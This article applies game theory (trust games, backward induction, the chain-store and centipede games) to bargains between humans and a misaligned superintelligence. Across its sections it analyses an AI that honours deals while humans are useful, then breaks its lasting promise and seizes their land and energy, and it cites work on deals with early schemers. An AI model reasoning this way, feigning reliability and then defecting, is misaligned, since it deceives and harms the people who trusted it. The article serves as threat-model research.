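# Endgame unraveling in bargains between humans and a superintelligence

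## The bargain and the game used to study it

Endgame unraveling is the collapse of cooperation between parties who know when their dealings will end. In the last round, neither party has any future cooperation to lose, so a party that gains by cheating will cheat. The other party foresees this and has no reason to cooperate in that round either, which removes the reward for cooperating in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The argument comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It bears on whether an artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at practically every task, could still have a reason to keep its bargains with humans if it had goals they do not share.

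One hope is that AI systems will have a reason to treat humans well, whatever else they want, as long as they depend on human labour and human-run infrastructure. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds versions of this hope among economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars. But this dependence may end, and both sides may be able to foresee roughly when.

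### What each side gives

In the law-review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than humans at every useful task, including maintaining its own computers. But steering robots around a server hall would take computing power that it could use to find primes, so it may do better to hire humans to maintain the servers and give them something it can produce easily in return, such as the formula for a vaccine. Humans can also sell raw materials. The running example in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) is an AI that makes paperclips and wants zinc that humans own.

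A third thing humans might offer is restraint. Salib and Goldstein mention an emergency system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips. An AI that needs those chips would give something in return for humans' promise not to use the system.

Human traders can take their disputes to court. Salib and Goldstein think that courts could also enforce small contracts between humans and AIs, such as a vaccine in exchange for computing time, if the law gave AIs the right to make them. They do not think courts could enforce an agreement between the two sides not to destroy each other, because if the AI broke it, no functioning court would remain to hear the case. For most of his analysis, Thompson supposes an AI strong enough to undo or evade any punishment a human government might attempt. In that case, which is the hard one and the one that matters here, nobody can compel the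 AI, so it keeps a bargain only if doing so serves its goals or if keeping bargains is itself one of them.

What humans supply in this trade may also lose its value. Robots may become cheap enough to look after the servers, and humans can sell a given stock of metal or land only once. The end date is the last round in which humans supply anything of value to the AI. Salib and Goldstein expect it to come late, if it comes at all, but they accept that their case for peace through trade fails once humans have nothing to offer.

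### Two promises

An AI that agrees to treat humans well makes an interim promise to behave well for as long as humans are useful, and a lasting promise to keep doing so once they are not.

The AI has a reason to keep the interim promise, because humans who are cheated today can stop supplying it tomorrow. It has no such reason to keep the lasting promise. After the end date, humans may be outraged, warn one another and resolve never to trust the AI again, but this does not hurt the AI because it no longer wants what they would withhold.

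The AI's reputation with humans can therefore affect the lasting promise only through what happens before the end date. If humans believe that the AI will still be kind to them later, they supply more willingly now, so the AI has a reason to look like a system that keeps its word permanently and to avoid any act that suggests otherwise. That reason is gone by the time the lasting promise falls due. What other AIs might think of a betrayal is a separate matter. Mohseni makes a similar point, taken from the theory of war, that a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it is stronger.

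The lasting promise is in danger only if keeping it means the AI must give up something it wants. Humans occupy land and use energy and materials. If the AI had no use for any of these, it could leave humans alone without losing anything, and Mohseni cites Barnett (2024) for the view that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. The worrying case is when humans are no longer useful to the AI but their resources still are.

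Related work studies bargains with much weaker AIs. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns misaligned systems that arrive too early to have a good chance of taking over, but that could help humans against more dangerous successors. In those deals the AI has to consider whether humans will keep their side. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that the AI's credibility also matters when humans cannot quickly check what they have bought. Humans can check evidence of misalignment on delivery, but they can probably confirm only in retrospect that an AI has refrained from a takeover. The lasting promise is an extreme case of this problem, because by the time humans can check it they have nothing left to withhold.

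### The trust game

A very small game can represent the bargain. In each round, humans move first and either supply or withhold. If they withhold, both sides get 0. If they supply, the AI either honours the bargain or seizes. If it honours the bargain, humans gain b and the AI gains a. If it seizes, humans lose ℓ and the AI gains a + g. Here a, b, g and ℓ are all positive.

| What happens in the round | Humans get | The AI gets | With b = ℓ = a = g = 1 |
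|---|---|---|---|
| Humans withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Humans supply, the AI honours | b | a | 1 and 1 |
| Humans supply, the AI seizes | −ℓ | a + g | −1 and 2 |

Suppose the two sides play a single round with every letter set to 1. Once humans have supplied, the AI gets 1 by honouring or 2 by seizing, so it seizes. Humans can foresee this, so they expect to get −1 by supplying and 0 by withholding, and they withhold. Both sides get 0, whereas both would get 1 if the AI could bind itself to honour the bargain.

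The game descends from one that the economist David Kreps published in 1990. Arce notes in *Taking corporate culture seriously* that the theoretical solution to Kreps's game also leaves the gains from trust unrealised, which fits badly with how people play it in experiments. Only one side has to trust the other, because humans can refuse to deal but cannot cheat. This is a simplification. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, both players are tempted to cheat.

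The 1s in the last column are chosen for convenience and are not estimates. If a seizure meant the loss of everything humans have, ℓ would be many times b. The zero stands for what humans get when they withhold, which may be less than they had before there was any AI. Mohseni distinguishes these two baselines because a stronger party can make life without an agreement worse than it was before the parties met. A bargain can therefore be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave humans poorer than if they had never built the AI. In the trust game, a positive b means only that humans do better with an honoured bargain than with no bargain.

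### The vocabulary

A strategy specifies a player's move in every situation that could arise. "Seize if humans supply" is a strategy for the AI even if humans never supply. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. "Withhold" for humans and "seize if humans supply" for the AI form an equilibrium of the single round.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium must meet a stricter condition, that the strategies are the players' best choices from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Suppose an AI plans to honour with a probability of 40 per cent and otherwise to seize. Humans expect −0.2 from supplying (0.4 × 1 minus 0.6 × 1), so they withhold. The AI loses nothing by its plan, because its turn never comes. This is an equilibrium, but it is not subgame-perfect, since an AI that did get its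 turn would do better to seize for certain. The stricter condition rules out promises and threats that a player would not carry out when the time came. A common way to find strategies that meet it is backward induction, which settles the last move first and then works back to the beginning, as humans did above when they predicted the AI's move.

When there are many rounds, it matters how much the players care about later ones. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one round later. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it comes in the next round and 0.81 if it comes in the round after that.

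Humans may also be unsure of the AI's type. A type is a set of goals or dispositions that a player may have and that the other player cannot observe. A committed AI honours its bargains in every round, however much it could gain by seizing. An opportunistic AI honours a bargain only while doing so benefits it. In a single round with every payoff at 1, humans are better off supplying if they think the AI is more likely to be committed than opportunistic.

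Common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without limit. For example, humans and the AI might both know that human labour will be worthless after round 50, but this is not common knowledge if the AI is unsure whether humans know it.

### Why an endless relationship can work

Suppose the rounds never end, and humans supply until the AI seizes once, then withhold for good. An AI that always honours gets 1 in every round, which is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … today, or 1/(1 − δ). An AI that seizes gets 2 at once and nothing afterwards. Honouring is at least as good if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ ½. For any payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ g/(a + g). The humans' threat is believable because, after a seizure, they expect the AI to seize again, so withholding is their best move. Steady cooperation is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the AI is patient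 enough. Honouring is worthwhile because seizing would end later trade, and in an endless relationship there is always more trade to lose. Thompson expects a digital system to be very patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. Cooperation is still not guaranteed. If humans never supply because they expect the AI to seize, neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, so permanent distrust is also an equilibrium.

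### The assumption that humans can withhold

All of this assumes that humans can refuse, which is doubtful for some goods. A strong enough AI can take zinc from a warehouse without its owners' consent, but, as Thompson points out, it cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced yet. Future work and output are therefore easier to withhold than land or finished computers, at least where the AI cannot force people to work. Withholding also takes coordination. The trust game treats humanity as one player, but a boycott by half the world's technicians achieves little if the other half take over their jobs.

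If the AI can take everything whether or not humans cooperate, humans no longer have an option worth 0 and lose ℓ whatever they do. Trust then plays no role, and the game is pure predation. Thompson analyzes a similar case, in which humans can neither punish the AI nor escape from it and so have no choices to make. The AI never trades, because it gains more by taxing humans (taking part of what they make and giving nothing back). It taxes them rather than taking everything at once only if it is patient enough. Some withholding remains even in this case, since people who have lost everything produce less afterwards. But these humans are not parties to a bargain, and no reputation for honesty is at stake.

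Biologists who study partnerships between species have found much the same condition. Mohseni reports that the mechanisms that keep such partners from exploiting each other all depend on leverage, the ability to withhold something the other needs, and that the partnerships often break down when one side stops needing the other.

### Who has written on the question

Thompson is the most hopeful of the main writers. He argues that even a superintelligence with no concern for human welfare would plunder humans completely only if it was short-sighted and humans could neither punish nor escape it. Salib and Goldstein take a middle position. They argue that ordinary trade would give moderately powerful AIs a reason for peace, but concede that an AI at the limit of power would have no such reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the whole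 idea of a bargain. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would probably not value promise-keeping for its own sake and would have no practical reason to keep its word to humans.

Part of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different promises, and each could be right about its own. Thompson's AI keeps wanting zinc, and his repeated games have no last round, so he is defending the interim promise. Yudkowsky and Soares attack a deal in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a later share of the universe's resources. That deal involves only a lasting promise, because humans would receive everything they are owed after losing their hold over the AI.

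The two promises are harder to distinguish when both sides can foresee the end date. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that cooperation emerges in their model only if the number of rounds is not fixed in advance. They find this assumption plausible because they expect human labour to stay valuable for a long time.

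## How a known last round undoes the earlier ones

Salib and Goldstein need an open-ended number of rounds because a fixed number, even a large one, changes the result completely. Suppose humans and the AI will play the trust game exactly five times, every payoff is 1, and both sides know all this. For simplicity, let δ also be 1, so that later payoffs count in full.

### Five rounds, solved from the end

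Backward induction begins in round 5. With no later round to protect, the AI chooses between 1 and 2 as it does in a single round. It would seize, so humans withhold, and neither side gains anything from round 5.

In round 4 the AI again chooses between 1 and 2. Another round follows, but the AI knows that humans will withhold in round 5 whatever it does now. Honouring the bargain would bring it 1 + 0 and seizing would bring it 2 + 0, so it would seize. Humans can work this out too, so they also withhold in round 4. The same reasoning applies in round 3, where the AI expects nothing from the two remaining rounds, and then in rounds 2 and 1. Humans therefore never supply, and both sides finish with 0 instead of the 5 each that five honoured bargains would have given them.

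Whatever the payoffs, the AI honours a bargain only if doing so raises the value of its later rounds by at least g. Here those rounds are worth 0 whether the AI honours the bargain or seizes, so neither its patience nor the number of rounds changes the result.

The table, calculated for this reference, shows what ultimately happens if the parties give up on the last round and try to keep the rest.

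| Humans supply in | Each side's total if the AI always honours | The AI's total if it seizes in the last of these rounds | Humans' total in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Rounds 1 to 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Round 1 only | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| No round | 0 | – | – |

The AI gains 1 by seizing in whichever round of trade comes last. Humans respond by dropping that round, which makes the previous round the last.

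The top row also shows that humans can lose by being unable to commit to supplying in round 5. Four honoured bargains followed by a seizure would leave humans with 3, which is better than no trade. If humans could bind themselves to supply in round 5 as long as the AI had honoured every earlier bargain, the AI would honour the first four to collect its 2 at the end. But when round 5 arrives, humans do better to withhold, and the AI knows it. If the final seizure would cost humans everything they have, they would not want to bind themselves at all.

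### The chain store and the twenty towns

The best-known example of this kind of collapse comes from *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978), which describes a hypothetical chain store with branches in 20 towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and the competitors decide in turn whether to open a rival shop, knowing everything that has happened so far. If a competitor stays out, it earns 1 and the chain store earns 5 in that town. If it enters, the chain store can accept it, and both earn 2, or start a price war, and both earn 0.

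In the twentieth and last town, the chain store has no later competitors to deter. It would earn 2 by accepting the competitor and 0 by starting a price war, so it would accept, and the competitor enters. The nineteenth competitor knows that a price war against it could not keep the twentieth out. The chain store therefore has no reason to start one, and the nineteenth competitor enters too. By the same reasoning, every earlier competitor enters, and the chain store accepts them all and earns a total of 40.

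Selten also proposed a rival theory, in which the chain store lets everyone know that it will fight and intends to do so in all but the last few towns. If it plans to fight in the first 17 and the competitors there stay out, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them enter and it fights a price war with each before the other seven decide to stay out, it earns 41, which is still more than 40.

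Selten accepted the induction as correct game theory but found deterrence a more convincing guide to play. The abstract of his earlier working paper, *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), calls the disagreement between the theory and plausible behaviour "disturbing". He explained the disagreement by supposing that people decide on three levels. At the level of routine, they do what has worked before in similar-looking situations. At the level of imagination, they picture how events might unfold. At the level of reasoning, they analyze a simplified model, which imagination has to supply. The levels can give different answers, and Selten thought people choose among the answers by routine, so a shopkeeper could accept the whole induction and still start a price war.

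That is a theory about people. It offers no reason to expect the same of an AI whose calculations directly settle what it does.

The threat to fight in Selten's game works like the promise to honour in the trust game. In both, one player stays for the whole game and wants to influence the others. The chain store wants them to keep out of a town, and the AI wants them to supply. To achieve this, the player who stays must sometimes accept the lower of two immediate payoffs. The chain store gives up 2 when it fights, and the AI gives up g when it honours. This sacrifice makes sense only if it changes what the others do later, and by backward induction it cannot.

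The AI's promise is more fragile than the chain store's threat, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, lists "always fight" and "never enter" as an equilibrium of the chain-store game. It is not subgame-perfect, because the chain store would not really fight in the last town, but no competitor enters and finds this out. The AI, however, has to act on its promise whenever humans supply. The finite trust game therefore has no equilibrium with any trade, subgame-perfect or not. This can be shown with a short proof made for this reference. In the last round in which humans supply with positive probability, the AI has no more trade to lose, so it seizes, and humans would have done better to withhold.

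### What the induction depends on

The first condition is that the last round is common knowledge. Suppose humans and the AI both know that round 5 is the last, but humans think the AI expects a sixth. Humans may then expect the AI to honour the bargain in round 5 to protect the sixth, and so supply in round 5.

A known last round is enough to start an unraveling, but it is not always necessary. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, Mehmet Mars Seven (2026) analyzes two players who share a resource, such as a fishery, which either can liquidate in any round. A player who liquidates alone gets five times the resource's current liquidation value, and the other player gets that value once. If both liquidate together, each gets twice the value. Liquidation ends the game, so nobody can punish it. Seven proves that both players liquidate at once in every equilibrium, even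 if the game could go on forever, provided that three conditions hold. First, liquidating alone now must always beat one more round of sharing followed by a joint liquidation. Second, far enough into the future, waiting one more round must always reduce the discounted liquidation value by at least a fixed fraction. Third, all the income still to come from sharing must eventually become negligible compared with the liquidation value. A seizure by a superintelligence that left humans unable to withhold anything afterwards would resemble liquidation, because humans could not punish it.

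The second condition is that the last round has only one solution. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) includes a proof that backward induction finds every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a finite game in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. There is only one such equilibrium if the player to move always has a single best move, but ties allow others. For example, an AI that gained nothing by seizing in round 5 could honour in that round if it had honoured in every earlier one, and seize if it had not, since both moves would be equally good for it. Humans would then supply in round 5 only if the AI had honoured until then, so the AI would have something to lose by seizing in round 4. A last round with several equilibria can have the same effect without an exact tie.

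Third, both sides must know the payoffs. If humans suspect that the AI may be a committed type, they cannot be sure what it will do in round 5. David Kreps and Robert Wilson based their reply to Selten on this kind of doubt.

The fourth condition is common knowledge that both sides are rational, so that each makes the choice that is best for it given what it knows. In the five-round game, the AI only has to be rational itself to seize in round 5. For humans to withhold in round 5, they must know that the AI is rational. For the AI to seize in round 4, it must know that humans know this. Each further step backwards adds another layer of knowledge, and humans who withhold in round 1 because of the induction rely on nine layers.

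### A move that rational players never make

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, put this last condition under strain with a game now known as the centipede. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, tells it as a story about coins. Ann has two piles in front of her, one of $2 and one of $1. She can take the larger and leave Bob the smaller, which ends the game, or pass both piles to him. Each pass makes an umpire add $2. In the shortest interesting version Ann has two turns and Bob has one:

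| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at her first turn | $2 | $1 |
| Ann passes, Bob takes | $1 | $4 |
| Both pass once, Ann takes | $4 | $3 |
| Ann passes at her second turn too | $3 | $6 |

At her second turn, Ann would take $4 rather than pass and get $3. Bob expects this, so he would take $4 at his turn rather than pass and get $3. Ann expects Bob to do that, so she takes $2 at her first turn. Both would have ended up with more if each had passed once. The trust game has much the same structure. Supplying and honouring each leave the other side with a choice, and the total grows as long as neither side exploits it.

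If Ann passes, Bob has seen her make a move that, according to the induction, a rational player never makes. By the induction, he should still take the $4 because Ann will play rationally at her next turn, but the only move he has seen her make does not fit that assumption. If he puts the chance that she will pass again above one in three, he does better to pass. Passing is therefore sensible for Ann if, before she starts, she puts the chance that Bob will reason this way above one in three.

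Rosenthal raised the difficulty with a small example and did not think that pure theory could settle it. He thought that what the second player should believe depends on facts about the players that the description of the game leaves out. Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, turned this point into an objection to the whole argument, using a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Each player may begin by believing that the other is rational, that the other believes the same, and so on, but either player can upset those beliefs by cooperating. A player considering a cooperative first move therefore cannot assume that the beliefs the induction needs will survive it. Pettit and Sugden conclude that the usual proof that rational players must defect fails, not that rational players must cooperate.

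In the trust game, the first departure from backward induction has to come from humans, because the AI has no turn until they supply. Suppose they have supplied in every round up to and including round 4. If the AI seizes now, it gets 2 and trade ends. If it honours, it gets 1 and some chance that humans will supply in round 5, when it could seize and get 2. Honouring is at least as good as seizing if that chance is at least one half, or, for general payoffs, at least g/(δ(a + g)). Because humans have already supplied against the prediction of backward induction, the AI has some reason to think they will do it again.

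It is harder to say how humans should interpret an AI that honours the bargain in round 1. The AI may have made a mistake, it may have different goals from the ones they assumed, or it may want them to believe that it does. A mistake is the least likely explanation for a superintelligence's behaviour. The other two explanations call for opposite responses, but humans can't tell them apart by observing the AI.

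### Aumann's theorem and its critics

Robert Aumann defended the induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) by proving that if the players' rationality is common knowledge at the start of a game in which they move in turn and see every move, the backward-induction outcome follows. The theorem covers games without tied payoffs, and its assumption is very strong. Knowledge here means certainty. A player counts as rational only if, at every point where they might have to move, they know of no strategy that would do better from there on. This includes points they know the game will never reach. Brandenburger reports that Aumann called common knowledge of rationality an ideal condition, in the sense of an ideal gas, and thought it rarely holds in practice.

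Small departures from the ideal are enough to get trade started. In one of Brandenburger's examples, Ann and Bob are both rational and each believes that the other is. But Ann also believes, wrongly, that Bob gives her an even chance of passing at her second turn. If Bob did think that, he would expect $4.50 from passing (half of $3 plus half of $6) and would prefer that to taking $4. Ann therefore bluffs by passing, planning to take the money at her next turn. Her only mistake is about what Bob believes about her rationality, but it is enough to make her depart from backward induction. The bluff fails because Bob actually expects her to take the money at her second turn, so he takes the $4 himself.

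Brandenburger also found that common belief in rationality does not guarantee the backward-induction outcome, even when nothing has gone wrong, if "belief" means giving a probability of one, as it does in ordinary probability theory. Bob may be certain that Ann will take at once. If she passes, the ordinary rules for updating beliefs do not cover the case, because he gave that move zero probability.

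In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, the economist Ken Binmore argues that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if the player left it. Leaving would be irrational, so it would give the others evidence of irrationality that they would be foolish to ignore. Binmore thinks the formal work misses what matters, because a model that leaves out their response cannot explain why anyone stays on the path. He also defends an equilibrium that the standard theory discards. In a three-move centipede like the one above, Ann takes at once while Bob plans to pass with probability one third. Ann is then indifferent between taking and passing, so passing would have been just as rational for her.

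In *Counterfactuals in wonderland* (2005), Dov Samet made a similar complaint as a joke. He points out that the players in Aumann's model know that common knowledge of rationality would hold for the rest of the game even after a move that contradicted it. Samet compares this with Humpty Dumpty, who is sure that he will not fall and also sure that the king's men would pick him up again if he did. Robert Stalnaker went further and proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply the backward-induction outcome. His theorem seems to contradict Aumann's, but Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, constructed a model in which both are true. Aumann and Stalnaker interpret the phrase "if the player were to reach this point" differently. Roughly, Stalnaker allows a surprising move to change what players believe about one another's plans, and Aumann does not.

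Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, answered with a second proof that avoids hypothetical moves. It assumes only common knowledge, at the start, that players will choose rationally at the points the game actually reaches. If play could go past the first move under that assumption, there would be a furthest point it could reach. The player who moves just before that point would know that the game will go no further, and would gain by stopping one move earlier. So play cannot go past the first move, and Ann takes the $2. Binmore's question about what Bob would think after a pass does not come up, because nobody passes under Aumann's assumption.

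*Keep "hoping" for rationality* (Baltag, Smets and Zvesper, 2009) defends the induction in another way, by showing that a player can consistently believe the other will play rationally in the future, even after any number of irrational moves. This makes the induction coherent, but it doesn't make it wise to hold the belief so firmly, and few people would do so after a long run of evidence against it.

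In a bargain with a superintelligence, humans might be confident that the AI was rational, but the AI could hardly be certain that humans would act on nine layers of reasoning about reasoning, since people in laboratory experiments seldom do. An AI that knew this would have a motive to honour early bargains and wait for a better moment to seize. But these objections don't apply to round 5, because Rosenthal, Binmore, Pettit and Sugden all dispute only the step from the last round to the earlier ones. In round 5, an opportunistic AI can see that a payoff of 2 is better than 1 without considering anyone's beliefs.

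### Players who are only roughly rational

Another group of replies keeps the known last round but relaxes the assumption that players are fully rational. Rosenthal proposed that players should treat each other's later moves as risks, like the weather. He used to ask people about a game in which they could take a sure sum or leave the decision to a stranger. The stranger could then give them $1 million and keep $1, or leave both with nothing. Even when told the stranger was very sensible, people would accept a sure sum below $1 million. Rosenthal inferred that nobody relies completely on another person's rationality when the stakes are high.

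To show the effect of such doubts, he supposed that a player picks the better of two moves with a probability of 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference between their expected payoffs. In his own, longer centipede, the last player then passes by mistake 10 per cent of the time. The player before therefore loses less on average by passing, and passes 22 per cent of the time. The chance of passing keeps rising as one works back through the game, and reaches 100 per cent before one gets to the first move.

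The next table, calculated for this reference, applies his formula to the five-round trust game. The one difference in the rules is that a seizure destroys the humans' ability to supply, so trade cannot resume afterwards. Each honouring percentage is the chance that the AI honours if humans have supplied.

| Round | Both err: humans supply | Both err: AI honours | Only humans err: humans supply | Only humans err: AI honours |
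|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 89% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 66% | 66% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 51% | 44% | 19% | 0% |
| 4 | 33% | 24% | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 18% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

When both sides err, cooperation is likely at first and becomes less likely as the end approaches. The last two columns are more relevant to a superintelligence. This AI never makes a mistake, but it still honours in round 1 because humans who may later supply by mistake are worth keeping. Honouring is only slightly better than seizing (an expected 2.06 against 2), but in a longer game the same AI would honour in every round except the last four. This result depends on the altered rule, because if humans could still supply by mistake after a seizure, the AI would lose nothing by seizing at once.

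In a 1980 paper on colluding firms, the economist Roy Radner relaxed the definition of equilibrium instead. In a near-equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. Suppose the trust game lasts H rounds, humans supply until the first seizure, and the AI always honours. The AI's best deviation is to seize in the last round, which gains it 1 in total, or an average of 1/H per round. Over 100 rounds the average gain is 0.01 per round, and an AI that ignored gains of that size would honour throughout.

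The result depends heavily on how many rounds the gain is averaged over. If an AI in round 100 counts only the rounds that remain, its average gain is 1, because only one round is left. If ε is 0.1 per remaining round, trade has to stop nine rounds before the end, however long the game is (both figures are calculations made for this reference). Radner's idea therefore supports trade for nearly all of a long relationship, as long as the last temptation is about as large as the others. It may be far larger, because at the end date the AI could take the land and energy that humans still hold. "Near enough" is also a strange standard for a system that can find the exact optimum with almost no effort, though it suits people, who may not find the last 1 per cent worth working out.

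In 1985, Abraham Neyman studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a limit on how complicated strategies can be. He modeled the players as simple machines, each with a fixed number of internal states as memory. To cooperate until the last round and then defect, a machine has to count the rounds, which takes at least as many states as there are rounds. If both machines have at least two states but fewer than the number of rounds, full cooperation is an equilibrium. Neyman also proved that in very long games, cooperation can be nearly complete even between machines that can count the rounds, provided their number of states grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds.

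In the trust game, limiting the AI's ability to count rounds helps, but limiting the humans' ability does not. An AI with fewer than five states could not single out round 5. The most it could get by seizing earlier is a total of 5, by seizing in round 4, and it gets the same total by honouring throughout. If the AI can count and its partners cannot, they keep supplying, and it honours four times and then seizes in round 5. A superintelligence will be able to count to the end date, so it will not have the limit that helps.

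Seven's proposal of September 2026, which he calls a simple Nash equilibrium, needs no mistakes and no shortage of memory. A player chooses one rule, possibly with an element of chance, and must use the same rule at every turn. Seven applies this to a prisoner's dilemma of H rounds. In each round, R is a player's payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets T, and the one who cooperates gets S, with T > R > P > S. The rule in question is to cooperate until someone defects and to defect ever after. Both players following this rule with certainty is an equilibrium of Seven's kind exactly when

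(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

A player gains T − R by defecting once and loses R − P in each later round of punishment. The player cannot save the defection for the last round, because being slightly more ready to defect there means being slightly more ready to defect in every round. In a game of H rounds, a small readiness to defect is about equally likely to cause the first defection in any round, so on average (H − 1)/2 rounds of punishment follow. This readiness does not pay if the average loss is at least as large as the gain. With T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0, three rounds are enough.

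The matching condition in the trust game, calculated for this reference, is (H − 1)a ≥ 2g. With every payoff at 1, the five-round game easily meets this condition, so an AI bound to one rule would honour all five bargains. It would do so even if seizing in round 5 gained it as much as 6, because it could not seize then without risking the earlier rounds.

But the restriction assumes away what makes a superintelligence dangerous in the last round, its ability to recognize that round and act accordingly. Seven's condition would describe an AI that could not tell the rounds apart, or one whose training had given it a single disposition for all of them. In the second case, the trade survives because the AI is already close to being a committed type, and humans would have to know that before round 1.

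## How human usefulness declines, and when the decline breaks the bargain

Backward induction in the five-round game starts from a last round that both sides know. Human usefulness may have no such endpoint. It could decline for centuries without reaching zero, and in some economic models people have paid work forever. The bargain can still break, because the AI compares the value of future trade with the gain from seizing what people own, and that gain need not shrink.

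### Work that an AI could do better itself

Humans may keep an absolute advantage at some tasks, meaning they can do them at lower cost than any AI. Salib and Goldstein mention delicate physical work, where human hands may outperform robots for a long time. They also speculate that AIs trained on human writing might prefer people to do certain jobs. But Salib and Goldstein expect these advantages to run out eventually, so their case for lasting trade rests on comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to do a job.

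Their example is a tax lawyer, Alice, who bills her clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Although Alice is twice as fast, doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. If Alice were the AI in the trust game, that $200 would be *a*, her gain from an honoured bargain.

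Alice is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it is short of whatever the copies need. If that is chips, the prime-hunting AI can save computing power by hiring human repairers, who do not need AI chips to live, and paying them in something it has plenty of, such as energy. If energy is scarce instead, hiring people wastes it, because people need energy to stay alive and, by assumption, the AI can do the repairs with less. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do better to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

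Trade can therefore survive any increase in the AI's intelligence, as long as the AI stays short of something that human workers do not use up and has a valuable use for every extra unit of it. The AI partly controls whether this remains true. If it is short of chips, it will want to build more, and it may continue until electricity, which human workers also use, becomes the limit.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that wages stay above subsistence, as Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means technology that can replace people in every kind of work. In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker adds to output. AGI multiplies the number of workers, and even if factories multiply as fast, land does not, so each additional worker eventually adds less. Better technology could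 outweigh this effect for many years, but Barnett doubts it could do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because starvation shrinks the workforce and pushes wages back up. AGI removes that limit, because an artificial worker is worth running at any wage that covers its energy. People could then have a comparative advantage at some kind of work and still not earn enough from it to buy food. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of this within 20 years, though he expects people could live on other income.

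### Full automation in economic models

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what human work is worth once computers can do all of it and computing power keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless that work expands or becomes ever more valuable. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo proves that computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.

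Restrepo reconciles this with comparative advantage, which suggests that humans and AIs should specialize, by arguing that a fixed human workforce cannot keep pace with growing computing power. If only humans maintained the servers in Salib and Goldstein's example, a shortage of repairers would eventually limit the whole operation, and the AI would have to do repairs too. Similarly, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative prices.

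Wages remain above zero in this economy because every hour of human work saves some scarce computing power. But they stop rising, because nobody would pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Output keeps growing with computing power, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of at most 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that might one day exist. Eight billion brains would provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of that total (a calculation made for this reference).

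A positive wage is not enough by itself to sustain the bargain. In Restrepo's competitive market, people who do automated work earn exactly what it would cost to do the same work with computing power. An AI that paid this wage would gain nothing by hiring them. In the trust game, a would be 0, and the AI would lose nothing if humans withheld. Humans would have to work for less to give the AI a reason to keep trading with them.

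Restrepo also proves that total wages do not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that nobody seizes the zone and that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the workers also needed land and energy, they would have to compete with the AI economy for them, and Barnett's argument would apply.

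*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply, describes two further cases in which human labour persists. In the first, computing power reaches a ceiling, which leaves some tasks too expensive to automate. In the second, computing power grows without limit, but some essential physical task remains impossible to automate at any price. In other models, by contrast, wages collapse before automation is complete. If tasks complement one another, human labour can stay scarce and well paid until automation passes a threshold, after which labour is no longer scarce.

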